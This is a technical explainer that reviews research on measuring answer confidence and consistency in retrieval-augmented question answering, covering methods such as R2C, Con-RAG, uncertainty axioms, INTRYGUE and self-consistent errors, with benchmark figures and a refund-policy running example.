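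The retriever's contribution to inconsistent answers depends on how much the retrieved passages change when a question is paraphrased. The researchers grouped questions from Natural Questions by how much the passages retrieved for their paraphrases overlapped. When the overlap was at most 20%, giving every paraphrase the same passages raised agreement between answers by 25.5 percentage points. When it was at least half, agreement rose by only 4.3 points.

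Paraphrasing a question often changed the answer but hardly changed average accuracy. On TriviaQA, 56% of answers to the original questions exactly matched the reference answer, compared with 55% for the paraphrases.

That depended on good paraphrases, however. The researchers had to show the correct answer to the model that paraphrased the short-answer questions, because without it a question about someone's nationality could turn into one about ethnic background. On HotpotQA, exact matches fell from 37.0% on the original questions to 27.4% on paraphrases written without the answer, but only to 36.4% on those written with it. A live assistant has no correct answer to show, so some of the disagreement it measures will come from paraphrases that change the question. Rewording only the search query carries less risk, because the generator still answers the customer's own question.

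### Disturbing a search with several steps

Some questions need more than one search. If a customer asks how long they have to return headphones, the assistant might find on one page that headphones follow the standard refund period, search for that period, get the old policy page and answer 30 days. At each step, systems like this write a thought and a search query and then read the results, until they are ready to answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) introduces Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency (R2C), a consistency check for these systems.

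R2C first lets the system produce its main answer in the usual way. It then goes back into that search, makes one change and lets the system continue from there to a new answer. There are three possible changes:

- **Query paraphrasing** keeps the thought at one step but rewords the search query. "Standard refund period" might become "how long to send an item back", which could bring up the current policy page.
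- **Critical rethinking** adds a step in which the generator has to reject the information found so far as unhelpful, irrelevant or misleading, and write a fundamentally different query. If the original search was sound, the system should still get back to the same answer.
- **Answer validation** starts from the finished answer. A model summarizes all the retrieved documents, and the generator checks whether they support the answer and whether it fully addresses the question. If the answer fails, the system searches again.

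For each new answer, R2C picks one of the three changes at random, with equal probability. It applies the change at a random step, except for answer validation, which always comes at the end. After ten runs, the confidence score is the share of new answers that match the main one. Ordinary self-consistency uses the same formula and differs only in how it produces the answers.

Answer validation can't detect that the old policy page is out of date, since "30 days" follows from it. The other two changes can help, but only if a different query retrieves the current page. If the shop had never published its new policy online, the system would probably still answer "30 days" with any of the three.

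### How well R2C works

Soudani and colleagues tested R2C with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator in five multi-step systems: Self-Ask, ReAct, Search-o1, ReSearch and Search-R1. They took 500 questions each from PopQA, whose questions need a single fact, and from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Each search returned three Wikipedia documents. The researchers compared R2C with other methods that also produce ten further answers, and counted how many distinct documents each method used.

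| Method | How it produces another answer | Distinct documents | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-retained consistency | Keeps all retrieved documents and regenerates only what follows | 5.8 | 0.71 |
| Self-consistency | Starts the whole search again | 15.4 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning consistency | Cuts the main search at a random step and continues | 16.4 | 0.77 |
| R2C | Makes one of the three changes and continues | 24.7 | 0.82 |

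Asking the generator whether its answer was true also reached 0.77, slightly higher than reasoning consistency before rounding. Semantic entropy averaged 0.58. R2C had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and dataset. The exception was Self-Ask on MuSiQue, where R2C scored 0.76 and the method that kept the documents scored 0.81, so a wider search isn't always better.

The researchers attribute R2C's advantage to its greater variety of queries and documents. The table fits that explanation, but the methods also differ in other ways, and some of the gain may come from self-checking. In answer validation, the generator inspects its own answer, which is close to asking it whether the answer is true, and that question already worked well by itself. When the researchers used one type of change at a time, answer validation beat the random mix for Self-Ask. With Search-R1, paraphrasing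 did slightly better than the mix on HotpotQA, but the mix did better on PopQA.

R2C also outperformed reasoning consistency with two other generators, although the researchers could test only three of the systems with them. Its average AUROC was 0.81 versus 0.77 with Gemma2-9b-it, and 0.83 versus 0.74 with GPT-4o-mini. None of these generators is close to the strongest models of late 2026, and all the answers were short names or facts.

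In one worked example, the system had to name the home ground of an Australian football club and wrongly answered Thebarton Oval. Only one of the ten further runs repeated that answer, while others named grounds such as Adelaide Oval, so the confidence score was 0.1.

The second example is a false alarm, at least by the official grading. The question was who directed the 1987 thriller featuring the actor who played Bob Charles in *Not Necessarily the News*. The system correctly answered Adrian Lyne, but only four of the ten runs agreed. Its main search had identified the wrong actor, Bryan Murray. Two of the disturbed runs found the right one, Stuart Pankin, and reached Lyne through *Fatal Attraction*. Six arrived at a different film and director. The low score counts against R2C because the answer was correct, but it did reflect faulty reasoning.

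### Using the score to decline questions

Soudani and colleagues then had the systems decline any question with a confidence score below 0.9. A decision counted as right if the system gave a correct answer or declined when its answer would have been wrong. With R2C, 80.3% of the decisions were right, compared with 75.4% for reasoning consistency and 74.3% for self-consistency.

These figures look less impressive given the systems' low accuracy. By exact match, only 28% of their answers were correct on average, so declining every question would have been right about 72% of the time. On MuSiQue, where 13% of answers were correct, R2C's decisions were right 87.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for declining everything. R2C's benefit came from the other two datasets. It scored 78.6% on PopQA, compared with about 63% for declining everything, and 74.8% on HotpotQA, compared with about 66%.

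The researchers also report an F1 score, which combines the share of wrong answers that the system withheld with the share of withheld answers that were wrong. R2C averaged 0.86 and reasoning consistency 0.81. Withholding every answer would have scored about 0.83, better than reasoning consistency. A shop whose assistant is usually right would face a different trade-off, because every unnecessary refusal would withhold a correct answer.

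The scores were also useful for choosing between systems. When the five systems gave different answers to a question, the researchers grouped matching answers and picked the group with the highest total confidence. This gave 39.9% exact matches, compared with 33.0% for the best single system and 37.0% for the best other selection method. Always picking the best of the five answers would have given 47.4%.

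R2C needs fewer runs than competing methods. With three further answers, it reached an AUROC of about 0.77, roughly what self-consistency and reasoning consistency achieved with ten. It generated about 700 tokens instead of 1,700, but those counts exclude the computation used for searches, and R2C retrieves more varied documents. Its advantage also depends on the question. For the same number of tokens, R2C did no better than the other methods on PopQA in three of the five systems. For a simple question like the length of the refund period, repeating the same search may work just as well.

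### Training a system to be consistent

Disagreement helps a checker, but it is a nuisance for users, who expect the same answer however they phrase a question. The Capital One and Maryland researchers therefore trained it away. Their method, Con-RAG, takes six phrasings of a question, runs a separate search for each, and has the generator write four answers to each phrasing. An answer earns a higher reward the more it resembles the answers to the other phrasings. With n phrasings and g answers to each, the reward for answer j to phrasing i is

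r_ij = [1 / ((n − 1)g)] × Σ_u Σ_m sim(o_ij, o_um)

where o_um is answer m to phrasing u, the sum over u skips phrasing i, and sim measures word overlap. To save computation, the researchers compare each answer with only three others, one from each of three randomly chosen phrasings. The generator then learns to favour the answers that earned more than others to the same phrasing.

Suppose four phrasings of the refund question retrieve only the old page and always produce "30 days", while the other two retrieve both pages and produce "30 days" and "14 days" equally often. If matching answers count as 1 and all others as 0, averaged over the other five phrasings, a "30 days" answer to one of those two phrasings gets a reward of (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9, and a "14 days" answer gets 0.5/5 = 0.1. The training would push the generator towards the outdated answer. For short questions, the researchers add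 an equally weighted reward for matching the reference answer. In this simplified case, that would raise the reward for "14 days" to 1.1, just above the 0.9 for "30 days".

Con-RAG improved both consistency and accuracy on the short-answer datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B and separate searches, agreement on TriviaQA rose from 77.8% to 91.3%, and exact matches rose from 56% to 77%. On MuSiQue, agreement rose from 48.2% to 72.3% and exact matches from 8% to 23%.

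Rewarding agreement can help even without reference answers. When the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA for agreement alone, exact matches rose from 42% to 51.5%. They also used no reference answers on the long-answer datasets, where the share of Llama's answers that a judge rated correct rose from 74% to 78% on ELI5 but fell from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions. Their explanation is that a correct answer is easier to reproduce from different phrasings and passages than an invented one, so rewarding agreement usually favours correct answers.

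### Does consistency training weaken the warning?

Training a system for consistency probably makes agreement a weaker signal of correctness, because it removes the scattered errors that a consistency check can find. The errors that remain are more likely to be stable. This is an inference. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* warns that "consistency is not correctness" but doesn't test whether agreement still separates right answers from wrong ones after training.

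Answers can agree with each other even when most of them are wrong. After training, 92.7% of answer pairs on MuSiQue agreed when every phrasing got the same passages, but only 25% of answers contained the correct one, which is a looser standard than exact match. Even if all the answer pairs for that 25% of questions agreed, the pairs for the other 75% must have agreed at least 90% of the time, since (92.7 − 25)/75 = 0.90.

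Five answers form ten pairs, and if one answer differs from the other four, only six pairs agree. For the average to reach 90%, all five answers must have agreed on at least three quarters of the questions the system got wrong (assuming that the judge's verdicts are transitive). A score based on this agreement could therefore have an AUROC of at most about 0.62. For the untrained system, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.93. Both figures are calculated limits, and the real values may be lower.

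The researchers argue that being consistently wrong is better than being inconsistent and wrong, because the outputs are more predictable. That seems doubtful for a system with a consistency check. If a customer gets 30 days from one phrasing and 14 from another, the discrepancy is a reason for both the customer and the software to check the policy, which they wouldn't have if the answer were always 30 days.

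Other kinds of training offer indirect evidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on factual questions without documents. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the tuned ones, so instruction tuning can remove nearly all of the signal even when it doesn't reward consistency.

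*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports an extreme case in a small model trained on 64 multiple-choice questions. When rewarded for agreement or for matching the majority, the model could collapse onto a single answer letter for each question, mostly the same letter across questions. All its samples would then agree, whether or not they were right. A sufficiently large bonus for exploring other answers prevented the collapse. For long answers, Con-RAG guards against this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the accuracy figures show no sign of a similar collapse.

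*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) finds that training a model repeatedly on its own outputs changes its overall confidence much more than its knowledge, and that rescaling its token scores can correct that confidence afterwards. If consistency training worked the same way, sampling at a higher temperature might bring back some useful disagreement. But Con-RAG's results on Natural Questions aren't encouraging, since agreement fell only from 75.5% without randomness to 74.0% at a temperature of 0.5 when every phrasing was given the same passages.

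Letting each phrasing run its own search looks more promising. On MuSiQue, the trained system's agreement was 72.3% with separate searches and 92.7% with shared passages. By the same calculation as before, separate searches raise the upper limit on AUROC from about 0.62 to 0.96. A team using a generator trained this way would have more reason to vary the search and less reason to trust ten samples drawn from the same passages.

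## Why do retrieved documents distort measures of confidence?

Adding a retrieved passage to the prompt usually makes a model's repeated answers agree more. This is desirable when the passage is a reliable source, such as a shop's current policy page. But agreement can also increase when the passage is irrelevant or the answer is wrong, and in those cases it is a misleading sign of confidence.

In their 2025 paper on uncertainty in RAG, Soudani and colleagues tested Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B on about 3,000 questions each from PopQA, TriviaQA and NQ-open, a set of real Google queries. The models answered every question without a passage, with a random passage, with passages from ordinary retrievers, and with a passage known to contain the answer. Each time, the researchers drew ten samples at temperature 1 and calculated seven uncertainty scores. The table shows one of these, the eigenvalue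 score, which works as a count of the different meanings among the samples.

| Model and dataset | No passage | Irrelevant passage | Passages from a retriever (Contriever) | Right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, PopQA | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| Llama2, NQ-open | 3.06 | 2.48 | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Llama2, TriviaQA | 2.52 | 2.21 | 1.57 | 1.68 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
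| Mistral, NQ-open | 2.83 | 1.49 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 2.04 | 1.65 | 1.39 | 1.41 |

On PopQA, Llama2's score roughly halved with an irrelevant passage and halved again with the right one, so it responded to relevance. Mistral's score fell to 1.08 with either passage, so agreement among its ten answers couldn't be used to tell whether the retriever had found the right page or a random one.

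In Soudani and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, adding an irrelevant passage raised predictive entropy from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama2 and from 0.96 to 1.08 for Mistral. Predictive entropy measures uncertainty using the probabilities of the sampled answers, without grouping them by meaning. These results are exceptions to their conclusion that adding any context lowers uncertainty.

Some of the fall in the table may also come from the instructions. Only the prompts with a passage limited answers to ten tokens, and shorter answers have less room to differ. This doesn't affect the comparison between irrelevant and right passages, since both prompts had the limit.

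### Ten identical refusals

When Llama2 gave the same answer with and without the irrelevant passage, its eigenvalue score hardly changed on PopQA (2.27 without the passage and 2.22 with it) and rose from 2.21 to 2.45 on NQ-open. The drop in the overall averages must therefore have come from questions where the answer changed.

Many of the new answers may have been refusals. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) took TriviaQA questions that Gemma3-27B could answer by itself and added a passage retrieved for a different question. The instruction-tuned model declined to answer 97.6% of them, while the base model declined 3.8% and got 89.4% right. When the passage was on the right subject but didn't contain the answer, the tuned model declined 61.8% and answered 29.7% wrongly.

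If the model answers all ten times that the page doesn't give a refund period, the answers share one meaning and their entropy is zero. Token probabilities have the same weakness. According to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), trained refusals have entropy as low as confident correct answers. A refusal may well be the right response, but its consistency isn't evidence about the refund period. A consistency check should therefore set refusals aside before scoring agreement.

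When a model has no way to refuse, irrelevant passages can increase uncertainty. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) turned eight datasets into multiple-choice questions. They measured uncertainty as the number of options a system had to keep to include the right one with a chosen probability. For three datasets, they added ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On two of these, most RAG methods became less accurate and had to keep more options. Results hardly changed on the third, a set of coding questions that the model could mostly answer without retrieved documents.

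This test also differs from Soudani and colleagues' because the useful documents were still in the prompt and the measure sets its cut-off on questions with known answers. If a model becomes overconfident in general, that cut-off loosens and the system keeps more options, a safeguard that agreement among samples lacks.

*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) reports that retrieving few passages can make unsupported answers look probable. In the settings most prone to this, a score based on token probabilities improved sharply when the prompt contained two passages instead of one.

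### How should uncertainty change?

A fall in uncertainty is appropriate if the passage has made the answer more reliable. To separate good changes from bad ones, Soudani and colleagues defined five conditions, which they call axioms. Each compares the answer a model gives without a passage to the answer it gives with one. The table applies them to the refund question, where the correct answer is 14 days. Its last column shows how often semantic entropy changed in the required direction for Llama2 on NQ-open, with passages from Contriever.

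| Axiom | What the passage gives | Answer without it, then with it | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy did so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | 14 days | 14 days, then 14 days | Fall | 77% |
| Negatively consistent | 14 days | 30 days, then 30 days | Rise | 34% |
| Positively changed | 14 days | 30 days, then 14 days | Fall | 92% |
| Negatively changed | 14 days | 14 days, then 30 days | Rise | 36% |
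| Neutrally consistent | Delivery times only | 14 days, then 14 days | Stay about the same | Tested only on averages |

The formal version of the "positively consistent" axiom covers every question q and context c for which the model answers r₁ without the context and r₂ with it, r₁ and r₂ mean the same, and c supports r₂. In all such cases,

U(q, r₁) > U(q, c, r₂)

where U is the uncertainty score. The other axioms change the conditions and, where necessary, the direction of the inequality.

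Soudani and colleagues derive the two axioms about changed answers from the premise that a false answer should always have higher uncertainty than a true one. A measure that always met this premise would have an AUROC of 1, so no realistic measure will satisfy those two axioms on every question. The other three axioms are based on intuition.

Existing measures mostly satisfied the axioms that require uncertainty to fall and broke the ones that require it to rise. When Llama2 kept a wrong answer on NQ-open even with the right passage in the prompt, its average eigenvalue score fell from 2.34 to 1.22 instead of rising. On TriviaQA, however, predictive entropy rose as it should when Contriever's passages turned a right answer into a wrong one, from 0.89 to 1.36 for Llama2 and from 0.83 to 1.14 for Mistral.

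With irrelevant passages, the results depended on the model and dataset. All seven of Llama2's scores rose on TriviaQA although its answers stayed the same. On NQ-open, six of Mistral's seven scores fell, four by a statistically significant amount. Only Mistral on PopQA passed with every score.

These results also depend on how the researchers decided that a passage contradicted an answer. Their main test compared the answer with the dataset's reference answer, without examining the passage, and treated anything other than an exact match as contradicted. But ordinary retrievers often return passages that don't settle the question, and these give no reason for uncertainty to rise. Exact matching can also mark "two weeks" as wrong when the reference is "14 days". In a second test, an entailment model compared the answers with the passages, and the measures again failed the axioms that require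 higher uncertainty. That test also has a weakness, because it counted a passage as support whenever the entailment model found no contradiction.

### When the passages are false or disagree

The axioms assume that the context is true and doesn't contradict itself, and the shop can't rely on either. Suppose the generator would answer 14 days without retrieval, but the retriever returns only the old policy page and the answer becomes 30 days. The page supports 30 days and contradicts 14, so the axioms count the change as an improvement and require uncertainty to fall. A measure that satisfied them perfectly would give the outdated answer higher confidence than the original.

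If both policy pages reach the prompt, the axioms give no guidance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested a similar situation by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model either the right passage alone or the right passage plus two that supported a wrong answer. Stated confidence stayed about the same when the wrong passages were added, but it matched accuracy much less well. Adding two irrelevant or loosely related passages to the right one raised stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the added passages, and real search results may contradict one another less clearly. Stated confidence may also behave differently from agreement among samples.

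Liu and colleagues propose that when passages conflict, a model should fall back on the answer and confidence it would have had without them. This makes sense for trivia that the model may have learned in training. It would be a poor rule for the shop, because its refund period probably isn't in the training data and the assistant would be guessing from what other shops do. For irrelevant passages, their rule agrees with the axioms that confidence shouldn't change. They fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples built around these rules, and the average AUROC of Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence across four datasets rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

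### Correcting the score for support

Soudani and colleagues also use their axioms to correct existing scores. The system answers the question once without the passages and once with them, and then calculates

α = k₁ E(r₁, r₂) + k₂ R(c, r₁) + k₃ R(c, r₂)

corrected uncertainty = (k₄ − α) × original uncertainty

E is the entailment model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the two answers mean the same thing. R is a separate checking model's estimate, on the same scale, of how well the passages support an answer. The researchers used 300 questions per dataset to search for weights that satisfied the axioms and gave a high AUROC. With MiniCheck, their best checker, the weights k₁ to k₄ were 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20.

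If the policy page supports "14 days" and the generator gives that answer with or without the page, α is 1 and the uncertainty is multiplied by 0.20. If the generator changes its answer from 30 days to 14 after reading the page, the multiplier is 0.30. If the passages don't support the final answer at all, the multiplier is between 1.15 and 1.20. The multiplier therefore depends almost entirely on whether the passages support the final answer, and very little on whether the answer changed.

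With passages from Contriever, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | AUROC of semantic entropy | After correction with MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2, NQ-open | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Llama2, TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Llama2, PopQA | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Mistral, NQ-open | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.78 |
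| Mistral, PopQA | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The improvement may come more from the support checker than from the axioms, though the researchers take it as evidence for the axioms. For Llama2 on NQ-open, the AUROC rose by eight points after the correction, even though the share of persistent wrong answers with increased uncertainty fell from 34% to 33%. Lowering the weight on support for the final answer consistently reduced the AUROC, while lowering the other two weights mainly reduced the number of satisfied axioms.

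The formula treats irrelevant and contradictory passages the same because neither supports the answer. If the model still answers "14 days" when given a page about delivery times, the formula multiplies its uncertainty by 1.15, although under the axioms it should stay the same. The old policy page causes a more serious error. It fully supports "30 days", so the correction makes that answer look safer.

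Multiplying also has no effect on a score of zero. If all ten samples give the same unsupported answer, count-based semantic entropy is 0 before and after the correction. This problem did not arise in the tests because the eigenvalue score never drops below 1, and the researchers' version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities, which normally keep it above zero. A team that only counts answers could add a penalty for missing support instead of multiplying.

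### How copying affects entropy

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models to find out why entropy is a poor measure of confidence once the prompt contains documents. They studied next-token entropy within a single answer, not the spread of meanings across several samples.

One proposed explanation starts with attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of them, called induction heads, continue patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely to come next. When a retrieved policy page contains "the refund period is 14 days" and the answer has reached "the refund period is", an induction head makes "14" more probable, which lowers the entropy of the model's next-token prediction.

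Entropy neurons in the model's last layer have the opposite effect. They add a large component to the model's final state that changes the scores of all possible tokens by nearly the same amount. This wouldn't affect the probabilities by itself, but the model then rescales the final state according to its size, which shrinks the differences between token scores and flattens the probabilities, as a higher temperature would. Earlier research had linked induction heads to these neurons only in controlled tests with repeated text.

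Kuleshova and colleagues tested whether the same link exists when a model answers from a passage by disabling parts of several models. They chose correct answers from CoQA that involved a lot of copying and replaced the output of the five strongest induction heads with its average value. This made the correct answers less probable and raised entropy, both by more than doing the same to five random heads. Disabling the induction heads also reduced the activity of the entropy neurons in all three models tested, while disabling random heads made almost no difference. Disabling 30 entropy neurons lowered entropy, while disabling 50 random neurons in the same layer barely changed it.

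Copying therefore lowers entropy directly and raises it indirectly through the entropy neurons. The direct effect must be stronger, since entropy rose overall when the researchers disabled the heads. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that the indirect effect still makes some supported answers look doubtful, which causes false alarms. The experiments support each step in this explanation but don't establish how many false alarms it accounts for.

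### Does adjusting for copying help?

INTRYGUE is also the name of their detector, which lowers the uncertainty of an answer when the induction heads were busy copying:

INTRYGUE = f(s₁, …, s_k) × g(e₁, …, e_n)

The e values are the entropies of the answer's n tokens. The s values are the "sink rates" of k induction heads. A head's sink rate is the share of its attention that goes to a single filler token, such as a punctuation mark or line break. A high rate suggests that the head found nothing to copy. For long answers, the researchers multiply the lowest sink rate by the highest token entropy. For short answers, they use averages.

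They compared it with other detectors on RAGTruth, a set of model responses in which people have marked statements that the documents don't support. The table gives AUROCs for the version designed for long answers. Lookback Lens is a trained classifier that compares a model's attention to the context with its attention to its own answer so far.

| Method | Questions, Mistral-7B | Questions, Llama-2-7B | Questions, Llama-2-13B | Summaries, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Llama-2-7B | Summaries, Llama-2-13B |
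|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRYGUE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Semantic entropy scored only 0.60 and 0.53 on questions for the two 7B models, not far above guessing. Token probabilities can also do badly on this dataset. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* reports that perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to its own wording, had an average AUROC of 0.584 on 875 RAGTruth answers.

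Besides the presence of documents, long answers and a small number of samples may also explain these low figures. The median answer had 93 words for Mistral-7B and 168 for Llama-2-7B, and long answers are hard to group by meaning. The comparison used five extra samples instead of the usual ten. On CoQA, where the prompt also contains the source text but the median answer has only two to five words, semantic entropy scored 0.79 for Mistral-7B and 0.64 for Llama-2-7B. It scored 0.82 for the newer Llama-3.1-8B, slightly above INTRYGUE's 0.81.

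Adjusting for copying also helped less on CoQA. INTRYGUE beat average token entropy by 0.05 for Llama-2-7B, but for the other five models the difference was no more than 0.01 in either direction. Some short answers require a conclusion that the model can't copy from the text. When Llama-3.1-8B answered yes or no, average token entropy falsely flagged 31% of the good answers, and INTRYGUE falsely flagged 43%.

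INTRYGUE needs access to attention values, so it doesn't work with models that are only available through an API. It also estimates whether the retrieved documents support an answer, not whether the answer is true. If the generator copies "30 days" from the old policy page, the low sink rate makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

### Overall level and ranking

Soudani and colleagues found that passages can make a model look too certain, while Kuleshova and colleagues argue that supported answers can look too uncertain. Both can be true because the two groups make different comparisons. Soudani and colleagues compare average uncertainty on the same questions with and without passages. Kuleshova and colleagues compare good and bad answers when documents are always present. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so passages can greatly lower average uncertainty without changing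 AUROC.

The table gives Soudani and colleagues' average eigenvalue scores for Llama2 on NQ-open before and after adding Contriever's passages. It shows both the fall in the average and the difference that remains.

| What happened to the answer | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 2.13 | 1.19 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 3.56 | 1.18 |
| Stayed wrong | 2.45 | 1.38 |
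| Changed from right to wrong | 2.24 | 1.50 |

Average uncertainty fell in every group, including the two where the final answer was wrong. With passages, right answers still had lower average uncertainty than wrong ones, but only by about 0.2 to 0.3. The eigenvalue score's AUROC with passages was 0.64, so many wrong answers had lower uncertainty than right ones. An effect like the one Kuleshova and colleagues describe could contribute to this overlap by raising the uncertainty of some supported answers, although their experiments didn't test the eigenvalue score.

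The fall in the average matters most when a system uses a fixed limit. Suppose the shop tests its assistant without passages and decides to withhold any answer whose samples contain more than two meanings. Once passages go into the prompt, far fewer answers will exceed that limit, and some of the answers that newly pass will be wrong. The shop would have to reset the limit using answers written from retrieved passages. If the assistant searches for some questions and answers others from memory, each group needs its own limit.

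## What if every repeated answer is wrong in the same way?

Suppose the retriever returns only the shop's old policy page. The main answer gives the refund period as 30 days, and so do all ten samples. The share of matching samples is 1, the semantic entropy is 0, and the passage supports the answer. But the refund period is now 14 days, and drawing another hundred samples would probably produce the same wrong answer each time.

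A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample. It can come from a retrieved passage, as it does here, or from the model's training. Errors from training are easier to isolate because researchers can test a model without giving it any documents.

### Errors that come from the model's memory

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave models science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA) without retrieved passages. For each question, they collected one answer at temperature 0 and 15 at temperature 0.5, then compared them using an entailment model. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 responses meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

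They tested nine models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Consistency checks may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. The many unanimous hallucinations in Pawar and colleagues' tests also suggest this, though their grouping method treated some differing answers as the same.

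Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues labelled self-consistent might not stay consistent with more samples or a higher temperature. A model that occasionally answers differently can still give the same answer in all 15 samples, especially at a temperature as low as 0.5.

The researchers then built two test sets for each model and dataset by mixing right answers with either inconsistent errors or self-consistent errors. The table gives AUROCs for Llama3.1-8B on SciQ.

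| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails here largely because of how the researchers chose the errors. They picked wrong answers on which 15 samples agreed, then calculated entropy from ten samples at the same temperature, so nearly all of these errors will have an entropy close to zero. A right answer can tie with such an error but can hardly have lower entropy, so the AUROC can't rise much above 0.5. Across the four models and two datasets in this comparison, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

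The same selection also inflates the 0.88, because that test set leaves out the errors that entropy can't find. If half of a model's errors were self-consistent, the AUROC on all its errors would be roughly the average of 0.88 and 0.46, or 0.67. The other three detectors are better evidence of how hard these errors are to find, since none of them compares samples. All three did worse on self-consistent errors, so repeated mistakes usually come with fewer other signs of uncertainty as well.

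### How often it happens with retrieval

In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) measured unanimous errors in two RAG systems. GPT-4o-mini answered questions from six datasets, with five samples per question at temperature 1. One system used an ordinary retriever that compares embeddings. The other used a knowledge graph, which stores facts from the documents as links between people, places and other entities. This second system looked up the entities in the question and followed their links, and it could fall back on ordinary retrieval. The table shows the share of wrong answers on which all five samples agreed, with the number of wrong answers in brackets.

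| Dataset | Ordinary retriever | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe) | 84% (25) | 67% (27) |
| RealMedQA (clinical) | 9% (11) | 8% (12) |
| HotpotQA | 59% (78) | 46% (94) |
| HotpotQA, shared document collection | 45% (58) | 18% (73) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 79% (61) | 55% (76) |
| MuSiQue | 51% (47) | 42% (57) |
| All six | 59% (280) | 42% (339) |

With the ordinary retriever, more than half of the errors therefore showed no disagreement for a consistency check to detect. Even if a score ranked all the other errors perfectly, its AUROC over the six datasets could be at most about 0.71, because a unanimous error can at best tie with a unanimous right answer. For 2WikiMultiHopQA alone, the limit would be about 0.61. More samples help only a little. With 20 samples instead of five, 68% of the errors on 2WikiMultiHopQA were still unanimous.

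Julka attributes many of these errors to "retrieval-state lock-in", in which every sample depends on the same faulty search result. One question was which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the system retrieved material about a neighbouring temple of Ramesses II and named Ramesses in all five samples. Searching again for each sample doesn't necessarily prevent this. In one run on HotpotQA, the graph system ran a new search for each sample but started from almost the same entities, with an average overlap of 0.99.

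Lock-in can also happen when the search finds nothing and the model answers from memory every time. Julka produced many such cases in a stress test that switched off the fallback searches and other parts of the system. In that test, 158 of the 178 unanimous errors came from empty searches, which software can easily detect. In the normal graph system, however, the logs include the search route for 89 of the 141 unanimous errors, and all 89 searches had returned something.

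The percentages in the table are upper limits on lock-in, since a model can also repeat a mistake even with good passages, and some benchmark questions are ambiguous. Julka's other checks flagged 134 of the 141 unanimous errors at least once, but most of those flags came from a check on the graph that hardly separated right answers from wrong ones on several datasets. In the Osireion case, the retrieved passages contradicted the answer, so checking the answer against them would have exposed the error. On a question about the Baltic Cup, a football tournament, the passages appeared to support the wrong answer, and none of the checks flagged it. The shop's old refund page causes the same problem because it also supports a wrong answer.

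### Do detectors find errors or instability?

A model can also repeat an error even when the prompt changes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice tests with varied prompts. Depending on the test, the researchers shuffled the answer options, changed the worked examples in the prompt, or paraphrased the text. They counted an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt led to the same choice at least 80% of the time.

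Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in stability. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35% of the questions right on Med-HALT, a medical test, but shuffling the options changed Llama2's answer at least once on 61% of the questions and Llama3's on 31%. A team that watched for changing answers would therefore get fewer warnings from Llama3, even though it was wrong about as often. On another test, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently answered that Rosa Parks was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but the story about Parks is much more common online.

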